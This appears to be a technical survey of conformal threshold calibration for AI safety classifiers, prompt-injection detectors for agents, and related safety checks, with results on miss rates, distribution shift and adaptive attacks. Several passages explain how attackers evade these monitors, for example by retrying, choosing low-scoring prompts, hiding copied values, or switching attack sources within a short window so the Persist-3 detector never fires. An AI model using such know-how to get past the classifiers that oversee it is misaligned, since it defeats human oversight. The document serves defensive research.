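The tests used AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks of prompt injection against agents. AgentDojo covers banking, office work, Slack and travel. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Rahman and colleagues recorded the agents' runs under attack, then applied different thresholds to the recordings. They randomly split the recordings into calibration and test sets 20 times. Reusing recordings takes little compute and makes comparisons repeatable, but the agent can't try another approach after a block, so the figures for completed tasks are estimates.

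For each role, the method picks the highest threshold at which

(violated calibration fields allowed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration fields in the role. This is conformal risk control with a loss of 1 for each violated field that the system allows.

### One limit for all fields

On InjecAgent with GPT-4o-mini, a 10% limit on violations across all fields let through every attacked target field. The overall violation rate was only 2.9% because target fields were a small part of the total. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the same limit allowed violations in 10.5% of target fields. Separate thresholds allowed no target-field violations in either test.

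These results follow from the α/w bound. Target fields made up about 12% of all fields on AgentDojo, so even a 1% overall limit could allow violations in about 8% of target fields.

Changing how a single overall loss combines the fields did not solve the problem. Rahman and colleagues tried four versions, including a plain average and one that gave riskier fields more weight, aiming for at most 1% violations in target fields. Under each version, at least one model averaged 3.2% or more, and under one the worst model reached 21.2%. With separate thresholds, the six models averaged between 0.0% and 0.3%.

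*When accuracy hides risk* (2026) found the same pattern in a system that confirms a safety check in surgical videos. The rate of false confirmations was about 10% overall but 17% to 21% for videos on which experts disagreed. Counting those errors 5 or 11 times as heavily still left the rate for these videos at 16% to 19%.

The range of 0.0% to 0.3% comes from the score that uses the attacker's text. With the realistic score and a 2% limit, the range was 0.0% to 0.2%, so the weaker detector was about as safe. But some of these zeros come from small tests. In one set of results, zero observed violations were compatible with a true rate of up to 2.1%, so the test alone could not confirm a 1% limit.

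### The cost in completed tasks

The next table gives averages for the six models with the realistic score. The fixed threshold imitates PACT, an existing defence, but doesn't reproduce the full system.

| Method | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, rejecting flagged calls | Tasks completed, restoring trusted values | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0.0% |
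| One conformal threshold | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| One fixed threshold | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Separate conformal thresholds | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

Compared with the fixed threshold, separate conformal thresholds stopped the remaining 2.1% of attacks but interfered with more than four times as many harmless fields. When the system rejected every flagged call, the agents completed only about a third as many tasks. Restoring trusted values recovered much of the loss, but this works only when the system has a trusted value.

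In the surgical study, adding a separate limit for disputed videos had a similar drawback. For one of the study's two scoring models, the share of correct confirmations made in time fell from 33.2% to 10.7%.

### Too few credentials

The target role had 145 to 531 calibration fields per model, enough for a 1% limit. The credential role had 0 to 22 per split. With n calibration fields, the smallest possible limit is 1/(n + 1), which averaged 6.7% for the model with the most credential fields and 63.6% for the one with the fewest.

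Rahman and colleagues therefore merged credentials with targets and commands. The merged group was large enough for a 1% limit, and they observed no credential violations. However, the guarantee covers only the merged group, and credentials are such a small part of it that the α/w bound is loose for them. All six models together supplied only about 91 credential fields, enough to support a limit of about 3% at 95% confidence, while a 1% limit needs about 300.

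They also tested whether dividing the permitted chance of failure unequally among the groups would allow more completed tasks. The unequal split did 1.8 to 3.1 percentage points worse than an equal one.

### Separate thresholds or the conformal correction

The method combines a threshold for each role with a conformal correction for sampling error. Rahman and colleagues tested each with and without the other to find out which one mattered. They applied the original thresholds unchanged in eight new conditions with different attacks or models, using a 2% limit for target fields.

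| Thresholds | Conditions within the limit | Highest violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed | 65.6% | 2.9% |
| One, conformal | 57.5% | 5.2% |
| Separate, fixed | 100% | 0.0% |
| Separate, conformal | 100% | 0.0% |

The improvement came entirely from separate thresholds. The conformal correction helped only after recalibration on data from the new conditions, when it raised compliance from 89.4% to 97.5% and lowered the highest violation rate from 2.9% to 0.8%. A guarantee that holds on average allows compliance below 100%.

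Another test set the thresholds using three of AgentDojo's four sets of tools, then had agents use the fourth. With six models, this gave 24 combinations. Separate conformal thresholds stayed within the 2% limit in all 24, compared with 19 for separate fixed thresholds, 14 for one fixed threshold and 12 for one conformal threshold. But they interfered with 42.2% of harmless fields, compared with 9.3% for the single fixed threshold, so some of their success may reflect how much they blocked.

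Separate calibration doesn't always help. *ConfGuard* (2026), which monitors agents that plan machine maintenance, tried it on data with six operating conditions. Calibrating separately made no difference to the monitor's alarms, even though the data seemed well suited to the method.

### Adaptive attacks and disguised values

Rahman and colleagues also simulated an attacker who tries several injections from attack families absent from the calibration data and uses the successful one that is hardest to detect. Violations in target fields rose to between 3.6% and 6.5% with the single fixed threshold, but none occurred with separate conformal thresholds. The attacker could not use gradient-based search, which automatically adjusts a prompt using the model's internal calculations, so stronger attacks may do better.

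A harder test removed the attacker's exact value from the text the detector could read. The detector works mostly by spotting copied text, and its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.39 for the version of the score used here. A fixed threshold set on ordinary attacks then allowed violations in 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating the separate thresholds kept the rate at 0.04%, but only by interfering with 84% of harmless fields. The earlier inequality implies that a detector with an AUROC of 0.39 that misses almost nothing will raise false alarms on at least 61% of harmless fields.

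Wrong role labels weakened the protection too. The violation rate in target fields was 1.9% with 10% of the labels wrong and 4.5% with 30% wrong. The single fixed threshold did worse, at 4.1% and 9.7%.

The results on new attacks, models and tools show how the thresholds behaved in those tests. The conformal guarantee applies to new attacks, models and tools only if the thresholds are recalibrated or the guarantee includes an allowance for how much the data have changed.

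### What the violation rate counts

The main violation rate in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* isn't a miss rate. For each role, it is

V = P(field is violated and allowed | role)

The denominator of V includes harmless fields. If attackers target only 1% of recipient fields, V can't exceed 1%, so a system that blocks nothing meets a 1% limit on V.

Rahman and colleagues recognize this and define a second rate that counts only attacked fields:

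V_att = P(field is violated and allowed | role, attacked)

V = π × V_att, where π is the share of the role's fields that attackers target. On AgentDojo, π was between 85% and 94% for target fields, so V and V_att were close. With one overall limit, GPT-4o had a V of 5.0% and a V_att of 5.5%. With separate thresholds, V_att was at most 0.4% for every model. Real traffic would contain far fewer attacks, so V could be very low even if V_att was high.

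Calibrating on attacked fields alone gives a guarantee for V_att that holds no matter how rare attacks are. This corresponds to calibrating a harm classifier only on harmful prompts.

V_att is a miss rate for the agent and detector together, because an attack that the agent ignores doesn't count as a miss. The detector's own miss rate is the share of violated fields that it allows. In one test split, GPT-4o without a defence had violations in 35.7% of its target fields. A single overall limit reduced this to 10.5%, so the detector missed about 10.5/35.7, or 29%, of the violated fields. In the same split, Qwen2.5-7B had no target violations even without a defence, so its 0.0% with separate thresholds doesn't show whether the thresholds work.

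The denominator also affects how many examples the operator needs. Suppose a role has 300 calibration fields, of which 30 are violated. A 1% limit on V allows two misses, since (2 + 1)/301 is just under 1%, but those two misses are 6.7% of the violated fields. A 1% limit on the detector's miss rate requires at least 99 violated fields.

### Robot movements

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) applies separate calibration to simulated robots. A robot's control model proposes several movements for a task, such as picking up a ketchup bottle, and the system selects one. A small second model predicts whether that movement will be unsafe, which nearly always means using too much force. If the prediction is above a threshold, the robot doesn't move.

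One published test compared a single threshold for ten robot tasks with a separate threshold for each task, using a 5% limit. With separate thresholds, the share of random test splits in which the robot met the limit on the worst task rose from 71% to 93%. The robot carried out slightly fewer of the selected movements (74% instead of 80%), and its success rate fell slightly, from 71% to 69%. The separate thresholds ranged from 0.041 for ketchup to 0.78 for cream cheese.

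The theorem in *BOKBO* limits the share of executed movements that are unsafe, but the calibration formula divides the number of unsafe executed movements by all decisions, including those in which the robot didn't move. Suppose the robot executes 10 of 100 movements and 5 of those 10 are unsafe. The calibrated rate is 5%, but half of the executed movements are unsafe. The proof applies the standard conformal argument, which covers only the calibrated rate.

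In the experiments, the robot executed at least 74% of movements on average, so a 5% limit on the calibrated rate would allow at most about 6.8% of executed movements to be unsafe. The observed median was 3.4%. The gap in the proof would matter much more for a robot that rarely moved.

*CORA* (2026), which controls agents that operate mobile phones, has a similar mismatch. Its formula averages harm over all proposed actions, but the text describes the result as a limit on the share of autonomous actions that are harmful. By contrast, *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) counts true alarms among the suppressed alarms and calculates a Clopper–Pearson limit from that smaller group.

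None of these rates is a miss rate, which for the robots would be the share of unsafe movements that the system executes. Without the safeguard, 8.6% of movements were unsafe. With one threshold, the system executed 80% of movements and 3.1% of those were unsafe, so about 2.5% of all movements were both unsafe and executed. The system therefore executed roughly 29% of the unsafe movements (2.5/8.6). Separate thresholds give about the same figure.

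### Passport-style photographs

*Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* limits misses in a system that checks synthetic face images against 14 requirements, such as no sunglasses and a uniform background. For each requirement, the system decides that the image complies, that it violates the requirement, or that the person should retake the photograph.

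The study compared two ways of calibrating each requirement with a 10% error limit. One combined compliant and violating images, and the other calibrated them separately. Separate calibration guarantees that, on average, the system keeps "violation" as a possible answer for at least 90% of the images that violate a requirement, so it wrongly passes at most 10% of them.

Combined calibration met its 90% target overall but kept the correct answer for only 37% of images that violated the rule against posterization, an effect that reduces an image to a few flat colours. Images that complied with the rule were the majority and dominated the average, much as harmless fields can dominate V. With separate calibration, the average for every requirement was between 89% and 92%. The figures varied more in individual splits, ranging from 76% to 100% in one of them.

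| Method | Violations wrongly passed | False alarms | Retakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined conformal calibration | 4.9% | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| Separate conformal calibration | 3.9% | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| Two tuned thresholds, no guarantee | 4.8% | 1.5% | 7.3% |
| Tuned confidence rule, no guarantee | 3.9% | 2.7% | 9.6% |

The tuned confidence rule let through as many violations as separate calibration and caused fewer false alarms and retakes. Separate calibration therefore offered a guarantee but did not perform better. These error rates may be optimistic because every image in the main tests violated exactly one requirement, which made violations easier to identify.

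Guaranteeing all 14 answers at once with the union bound was impractical, because each requirement needed at least 139 violating photographs for calibration and even the most common violation usually had fewer. As a result, the system asked for a retake of every photograph. Limiting wrongly accepted photographs doesn't require the union bound. The system accepts a photograph only if all 14 checks pass it, so a violating photograph gets through only if the check for its own violation misses it. The any-score rule for harmful prompts works for the same reason.

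The table below compares what each study's formula counts.

| Study | Error counted | Denominator | Limits misses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, main rate | Violated field allowed | All fields in the role | No |
| Rahman and colleagues, attack-conditional rate | Violated field allowed | Attacked fields in the role | Yes, for agent and detector together |
| Singh and colleagues | Unsafe movement executed | All decisions in the task | No |
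| Face images, separate calibration | "Violation" ruled out | Images that violate the requirement | Yes |

### Chat classifiers

As of December 2026, no published study appears to certify a chat classifier's miss rate separately for each harm type. Several studies cover part of the problem.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test for attack families. It used 11 attack methods against four language models and calibrated separately on prompts from each known method. However, its score measures how far a prompt's internal representation is from those of a known attack, not how harmful the prompt is. The conformal guarantee therefore limits how often a prompt from a known attack is falsely flagged as new. An operator could use the same division of the data to limit misses by calibrating a harm score instead.

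Sandoval and Topcu (*Regime-Conditional Verification*, 2026) tested chat safety classifiers on individual harm categories. They trained a small model to predict when a classifier's decision was wrong, leaving out one category at a time, and then introduced that category into the traffic. The share of unsafe items missed ranged from 10.5% to 40.9%, depending on the category. Their system corrects likely errors and checks that the detection rate stays close to its earlier level, but this check is a measured tolerance rather than a conformal limit on misses.

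Other conformal studies limit a different error or combine the categories. *ConformalGuard* limits false alarms. Standard calibration methods missed its 1% target by an average of about 1.2 percentage points, while conformal thresholds stayed within it. *C-SafeGen* (2026) limits the overall risk of unsafe text from a language model. *CRC-Screen* limits misses among hazardous DNA orders, but uses one threshold for all toxin families. When it left out one family at a time, it missed none of that family's 5 to 29 test sequences, but it could only certify a miss rate limit between 24% and 49% because the calibration and test data differed.

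*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, 2026) seeks a guarantee without calibration. The method draws a region around a classifier's internal representations of known harmful prompts, then checks whether the classifier would flag every point inside. All three toxicity classifiers tested failed this check. A failure shows that the classifier would miss some points in the region, but not how often real prompts fall on them.

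Calibrating by harm type now mostly requires data and testing. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a classifier with seven harm categories, each with its own score and an adjustable threshold that defaults to 0.5. Calibrating these thresholds to keep the miss rate at or below 1% on average would take at least 99 harmful prompts per category, or 693 in total, although public data on self-harm are sparse, according to the paper. Some existing benchmarks are large enough. The Instagram part of POLY-GUARD averages roughly 370 harmful examples per category, more than the 299 needed for a 1% limit at 95% confidence. But language models wrote those examples, so the guarantee would cover similar synthetic prompts and not necessarily what real users send.

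## New attacks and changes within a category

Separate thresholds keep every category within its limit when the mix of categories changes, but they don't protect against changes within a category. If people start sending bioweapons questions in a new disguise, the prompts still belong to the bioweapons category, but they may score lower than the calibration prompts. If they do, the threshold is too high and the miss rate rises.

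### How far the miss rate can rise

The total variation distance measures how much two distributions differ. For any set of prompts A, such as all prompts written in Zulu, we can compare the probability that an old prompt falls in A with the probability that a new one does. The distance is the largest difference for any set:

d(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

Here P is the distribution of old prompts in a category and Q is the distribution of new ones. The distance is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they never produce the same prompt.

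If A is the set of prompts that score below the threshold, P(A) is the old miss rate and Q(A) is the new one, so the miss rate can't rise by more than d. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a short proof that the same bound holds on average over calibration sets. A 1% limit therefore becomes 1% + d.

No tighter bound holds in general. Suppose the classifier misses 1% of bioweapons prompts. People then replace 5% of the prompts, all of which it used to catch, with prompts in a new disguise that it always misses. The distance is 5%, and the miss rate rises from 1% to 6%.

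The distance between whole prompts can greatly overstate how much the miss rate could rise. If people rephrase all their requests, the old and new prompts may have no text in common, which makes the distance 1, but the miss rate stays the same if the distribution of scores does. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a tighter bound that compares only the scores.

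*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the bound further by using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the shares of old and new scores below each possible threshold. Suppose old scores are spread evenly over 0.00, 0.02, 0.04, ..., 0.98, and every new score is 0.01 higher. The total variation distance is 1 because no value occurs in both groups, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is only 0.02.

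### Why the distance is rarely known

To use the total variation bound, the operator needs an upper limit on d. Hore and Barber (2026), in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, prove that samples can't provide a useful limit without further assumptions. If the scores are continuous, any upper limit that is valid at 95% confidence for all distributions must equal 1 at least 95% of the time. This holds for samples of any size, even if the two distributions are identical. Two samples of continuous scores have no values in common, so the data can't rule out that the distributions never overlap.

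A lower limit on the distance between old and new prompts is much easier to find than an upper limit. If 3% of old prompts and 20% of new ones score below 0.3, the distance is at least 17 percentage points, apart from sampling error. An operator can therefore show that prompts have changed, but not that they have stayed nearly the same.

Hore and Barber propose adding the same random noise to both distributions before comparing them. Samples can give an upper limit on this "blurred" distance, but the blurring can hide small changes in scores near the threshold. If every old prompt scores 0.311, every new one scores 0.309 and the threshold is 0.31, the miss rate goes from 0% to 100%. Yet with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.05, the blurred distance is only about 1.6%. Real scores can bunch like this, as the scores of SAA prompts did just below MTK's threshold.

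An operator can also use samples to bound the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, but this requires new prompts labelled as harmful. With 1,000 prompts, sampling error alone adds about 4.3 percentage points to the bound at 95% confidence. Counting how many of those prompts the system misses is more useful. If it misses none, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is 0.3%.

### Attackers who choose their prompts

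The conformal guarantee covers a harmful prompt drawn at random from the same source as the calibration prompts. An attacker who tests many prompts and sends only one that works does not draw at random, even if every candidate comes from that source. The attacker picks the prompt for its low score, so its score is not equally likely to fall at every rank among the calibration scores.

Retries have a similar effect. If each try has miss rate m and the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one of r tries gets through is 1 − (1 − m)ʳ:

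| Miss rate | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To keep the chance of at least one success in 100 tries below 5%, the miss rate must be about 0.05%. An on-average guarantee at that level needs about 1,950 calibration prompts in the category.

The 63% figure applies when the threshold's true miss rate is exactly 1%. Under an on-average guarantee, the true rate varies with the calibration set. Suppose the threshold is the lowest of 99 calibration scores and an attacker draws 100 new prompts from the same distribution. At least one prompt gets through if the lowest of all 199 scores is the attacker's, and the probability of that is 100/199, or about 50%.

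Real retries usually aren't independent, because the classifier tends to catch or miss all rewordings of a request together. This lowers a given attacker's chance of success, but an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it.

Attackers can also learn from each refusal, as PAIR does. Later attempts may then have a much higher miss rate than the first, and calibration on ordinary prompts does not limit that rate. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) studies people who change their inputs in response to a predictor, and its guarantees also rely on the total variation distance.

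Limiting the number of tries lowers an attacker's chance of success. If the operator closes an account after three flagged prompts and the miss rate is 1%, an attacker making independent tries has about a 3% chance of success per account. But a user who sends 1,000 harmless prompts to a system with a 1% false-alarm rate will trigger about ten flags. The operator therefore has to allow for false alarms, for instance by having someone review the account before closing it.

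### What unlabelled traffic can't reveal

Live traffic shows what people are writing now, but not which prompts are harmful. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues prove that labelled old data and unlimited unlabelled new data aren't enough in general to determine the right threshold for each class.

The proof compares two situations that can't be told apart without new labels. Suppose people begin sending vague questions about growing bacteria, and these questions score about 0.1. If home brewers send all of them, the right bioweapons threshold is 0.31. If people planning an attack send them, the right threshold is at most 0.1. The live text and the old labelled prompts are identical in both situations.

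Without new labels, a method must treat the questions the same way whether attackers or brewers sent them. To protect against attackers, it has to flag most of the questions, which causes unnecessary false alarms if the senders are brewers. Making decisions at random doesn't avoid this problem. The operator can avoid it only with a justified assumption about what has changed, such as that only the mix of categories is different.

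Han and colleagues also calibrated thresholds for classifiers of images and human actions with a 10% limit on errors, then tested those thresholds on data from a different source. The next table gives the error rate of the worst class, with the average number of labels per prediction in brackets.

| Change after calibration | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images to corrupted ones (CIFAR-100) | 61.3% (2.6) | 33.1% (3.6) |
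| Clip art to photographs (Office-Home) | 80.8% (1.6) | 13.6% (3.3) |
| Sketches to photographs (DomainNet) | 54.4% (4.9) | 38.3% (13.9) |
| One action data set to another (NTU to N-UCLA) | 100.0% (0.7) | 99.9% (0.8) |

Separate thresholds usually reduced the worst error rate, but it stayed above 10% in every test. On DomainNet, they raised the average error rate of the worst tenth of classes from 13.1% to 22.0%.

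### A labelled audit

New labels solve the problem. Han and colleagues describe an audit that sets a fresh threshold for every class. For a harm classifier with K categories, a limit α and an overall chance of failure δ, it works as follows:

1. Collect m independent harmful prompts from current traffic in each category. The number m can differ between categories.
2. Score the prompts with the current classifier and sort the scores within each category.
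3. Apply the high-confidence rule within each category, with a failure probability of δ/(2K) for each. If (1 − α)ᵐ is greater than δ/(2K), the sample is too small, so flag everything in that category.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every category then meets its limit on current traffic. For 12 categories, a 1% limit and 95% confidence, the audit needs at least 615 prompts per category, or 7,380 in total.

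That minimum gives a usable threshold, but it may be much stricter than necessary. To bring every threshold within ε of its ideal value, the audit needs a total number of labels on the order of

K log K / ε²

Each of the K categories needs its own labels, and the factor log K accounts for requiring all the thresholds to be accurate at once. The factor 1/ε² comes from sampling error, so halving the permitted error ε requires about four times as many labels.

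The formula gives the rate at which the required number of labels grows, not the exact number. It assumes a fixed limit and confidence level, and enough scores near each ideal threshold to locate it. Han and colleagues prove that, when the number of labels per category is fixed in advance, every method needs a number of labels that grows at least this fast in the hardest cases.

Labels are harder to collect for rare categories. If a category makes up a share π of harmful traffic and needs b labelled prompts, Han and colleagues show that labelling about 2b/π random harmful prompts is enough. In a simulation with 345 classes, 1.5b/π gave every class a usable threshold 90% of the time. At 1.5b/π, getting 615 prompts from a category that makes up 2% of harmful traffic means labelling roughly 46,000 harmful prompts.

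The high-confidence audit also makes predictions less precise. In a test with 60 human actions and 79 newly labeled examples per class, its predictions included 4.4 times as many labels as those from ordinary recalibration on the same number of examples. With 149 examples per class, they included 2.25 times as many.

### Detecting an unknown source of attacks

Regular auditing is expensive, so a warning that attacks have changed would help the operator decide when to run an audit. Qian and colleagues test whether a stream of attack prompts comes from any known source. A source is one attack method used against one language model.

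For each known source, they measure how far a new prompt's internal representation is from those of the source's prompts. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far from the source as the new prompt) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of calibration prompts from that source. A small p-value means that the source rarely produces such an unusual prompt. The detector converts it to evidence against the source, −log p, using the natural logarithm.

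Their first detector, Persist-3, combines the evidence in three steps:

1. For each known source, average the evidence over the last ten prompts.
2. Take the minimum of these averages, which belongs to the source that best explains the prompts.
3. Raise an alarm if the minimum stays at or above a threshold for three consecutive prompts.

Suppose the known sources are role-play and translation, and ten role-play prompts arrive. If their p-values are about 0.5 for role-play and 0.01 for translation, the average evidence is 0.7 against role-play and 4.6 against translation. The minimum is 0.7, so there is no alarm. If a new attack has p-values of about 0.05 for role-play and 0.01 for translation, the minimum is 3.0. The threshold in one set of tests was 2.386, so there would be an alarm if the minimum stayed that high for three prompts.

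The rule takes the minimum so that prompts don't raise an alarm just because they differ from one known attack. It averages before taking the minimum, so a single source has to fit all ten prompts. A switch between two known attacks can therefore cause a false alarm while the window contains both, but only briefly, because the rule uses only the latest 12 prompts.

The other detector, SR-DKW, accumulates evidence over the whole stream and adjusts the p-values for sampling error. Qian and colleagues left out each of 11 attack methods in turn and set the alarm thresholds using only the others. Each test stream had 1,000 prompts and switched to the left-out attack at prompt 501.

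| Result | Persist-3 | SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate for unseen sources | 0.458 | 0.648 |
| 95% interval | 0.335 to 0.627 | 0.490 to 0.793 |
| Alarms in 1,835 streams from one known source | 0 | 0 |
| Alarm rate after a switch between known sources | 0.006 | 0.003 |

Persist-3 therefore missed more than half of the new attacks within 500 prompts, and SR-DKW missed about a third. SR-DKW benefits from its longer memory. Its detection rate fell to 0.377 when Qian and colleagues restricted that memory to ten prompts. But the longer memory also lets evidence from before a switch affect later decisions.

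Both detectors are less reliable at detecting attacks that resemble known ones. For Persist-3, the correlation between an attack's distance from its nearest known source and its detection rate was 0.98. If a new source produces the same distribution of p-values as a known one, no detector that uses only those p-values can distinguish them. An attacker who switches sources before 12 new prompts have arrived can also prevent Persist-3 from ever receiving a window from a single source.

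The false-alarm results also depend on the data. On another split of the same prompts, with thresholds for shorter streams recalculated by the same rule, Persist-3 detected 41.4% of unseen sources and raised alarms in 10 of 2,425 streams from one known source. Choosing a threshold on validation streams doesn't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate in future streams.

To use either detector, an operator would have to separate attacks from ordinary traffic, because harmless prompts may also be far from every known attack. Monitoring only the prompts that the classifier flags would leave out the attacks it misses. An alarm also doesn't show that the miss rate has risen, because the classifier may catch the new attack easily. The alarm is mainly useful as a signal to collect new labels.

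### Thresholds left unchanged after a model update

A threshold can also become wrong when the system changes, even if the prompts stay the same. Some harm classifiers, called probes, read the internal activations of the language model they protect. If a developer updates that model, the probe may give the same prompt a different score.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect in 18 tests on 16 public model updates. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update, then left the probe and threshold unchanged. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests, fell by at least half in one and changed less in the other seven.

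The largest increase in false alarms, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version. Updating Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2 instead raised the miss rate on harmful prompts from 26.2% to 63.5%.

AUROC hardly changed in either case. It fell from 0.978 to 0.973 in the update that reduced detection, and it never moved by more than 0.0058 in the 18 tests. An operator who checks only AUROC would not notice that the scores had moved relative to the threshold.

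The operator can fix this problem without new labels. In nine of the tests, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and recalculated the threshold, which brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. To restore a limit on misses, the operator can do the same with the stored harmful prompts in each category. This works as long as the stored prompts still resemble current ones and the developers didn't train the updated system on them.

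### Prompt-injection detectors on new attacks

*Confidently Wrong* kept the threshold fixed and changed the attacks instead. The study set thresholds for three prompt-injection detectors to flag 1% of harmless prompts in a standard collection. It then measured the miss rate on injections from that collection and on three other kinds of attack:

| Attack | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 86M | Prompt-Guard-2 22M |
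|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections from the original collection | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Scams and misinformation hidden in documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Instructions in documents that change the output format or language | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

These results are consistent with the conformal guarantee, because the thresholds limited false alarms, not misses. But that limit didn't hold for new kinds of text. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 1.0% of harmless prompts in the original collection and 39.7% of harmless documents.

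Recalibration would help some detectors more than others. On the instructions that change the output, ProtectAI-v2 had an AUROC of 0.424. By the earlier inequality, it would have to flag at least 57% of harmless documents to reach a 1% miss rate. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model that the study also tested as a detector, missed 80.5% of the same attacks at its fixed threshold. But its AUROC was 0.909, which lowers the minimum to about 8%.

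Changes in harmless traffic also affect the false alarm rate. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions. At those thresholds, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model. After recalibrating for misses, the operator therefore has to measure false alarms on current traffic.

### Holding out a whole attack family

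An operator can estimate how a classifier will handle new attacks by pretending that a known attack is new. For each attack family, the procedure is:

1. Remove every prompt in the family from the training, validation and calibration data.
2. Train the classifier and set its thresholds using the other families.
3. Measure the miss rate on the family left out.
4. Put the family back and repeat with the next one.

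Randomly splitting all the prompts doesn't test performance on new attack families, because every family then appears in both training and testing. Removing a family only from calibration isn't enough either, since the classifier has already learned to recognize it during training.

Similar prompts in different datasets can also make results misleading. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation but 0.912 when Fomin left out one dataset at a time. On six datasets with their own test sets, accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points lower when the whole dataset was absent from training.

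A classifier can learn what a dataset looks like instead of what makes a prompt harmful. If every prompt in a dataset is harmful, the classifier can label them correctly from their formatting alone. Fomin found that a separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with up to 96.6% accuracy. The attack family left out should therefore also come from a different dataset, where possible.

Some defences do transfer to new attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests AdvGuard, which detects attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. With each of four attack families left out in turn, AdvGuard's miss rate averaged 0.02%, with no false alarms. Each test had about 2,000 examples, half of them attacks. But all four families have the same goal, so transfer between them may be easier than between, say, role-play and encoded text.

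*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that LlamaGuard-8B blocked 72% of 100 plain unsafe prompts but far fewer of their disguised versions. Rahman and colleagues ran a similar test for AI agents by leaving out one set of tools at a time.

The results for known attack families limit the miss rate for a new family only if the new family is exchangeable with them. Suppose the operator tests a finished classifier, with fixed thresholds, on 12 families that were not used to develop it. If the next family were exchangeable with these, its miss rate would exceed the highest of the 12 with probability at most 1/13, or 7.7%. Lowering that probability to 5% would take 19 families. But attackers design new methods to defeat existing defences, so a new family may well be harder to detect than a random one.

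### When to recalibrate

The operator should recalibrate after any change that can alter scores, including updates to the classifier, to the model whose activations it reads, or to the instruction given to a language model judge. The operator can reuse stored calibration prompts if the prompts people send haven't changed. A new attack or a change in how people phrase requests requires new labelled prompts.

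Regular checks can reveal changes that nobody has announced. Suppose the limit is 1% and the operator labels 299 randomly sampled harmful prompts from recent traffic in one category. The number of misses supports one of three conclusions:

- With no misses, the operator can be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 1%.
- With one to six misses, the check is inconclusive.
- With seven or more, the limit has probably failed, since this would happen only about 3% of the time at a true miss rate of 1%.

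Inconclusive results will be common, because even if the true miss rate is 0.5%, the chance of no misses among 299 prompts is only 22%. An operator who repeats the check every month also has to divide the permitted chance of error among the checks, so each one needs a larger sample.

If prompts change gradually, the operator can give recent calibration prompts more weight. Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink by a constant factor ρ with each step back in time, and prove the guarantee still holds in full if nothing has changed. If prompts have changed, the bound on extra misses gives less weight to older prompts, which are likely to differ most from new ones. In their test on Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below the 90% target for a long period, while the weighted version's coverage stayed close to the target.

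The weights must shrink slowly if the limit on misses is low. With ρ = 0.99, the total weight of all past prompts is always less than 99, so the system must flag everything to meet a 1% limit, however many prompts the operator collects. With ρ = 0.995, the operator needs at least 138 prompts to avoid flagging everything at that limit, compared with 99 when all prompts have equal weight.

When a new attack family appears, the operator can make it a separate category once there are enough examples. These examples should exclude the prompts that triggered an alarm, because the operator noticed the attack partly from those prompts' unusual scores. Qian and colleagues require a fresh calibration set for this reason, but they did not test recalibration after an alarm.

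If the developers also retrain the classifier on the new attack, they should recalibrate every category and measure false alarms again. Improving detection of one attack can worsen detection of others, as happened with MTK.
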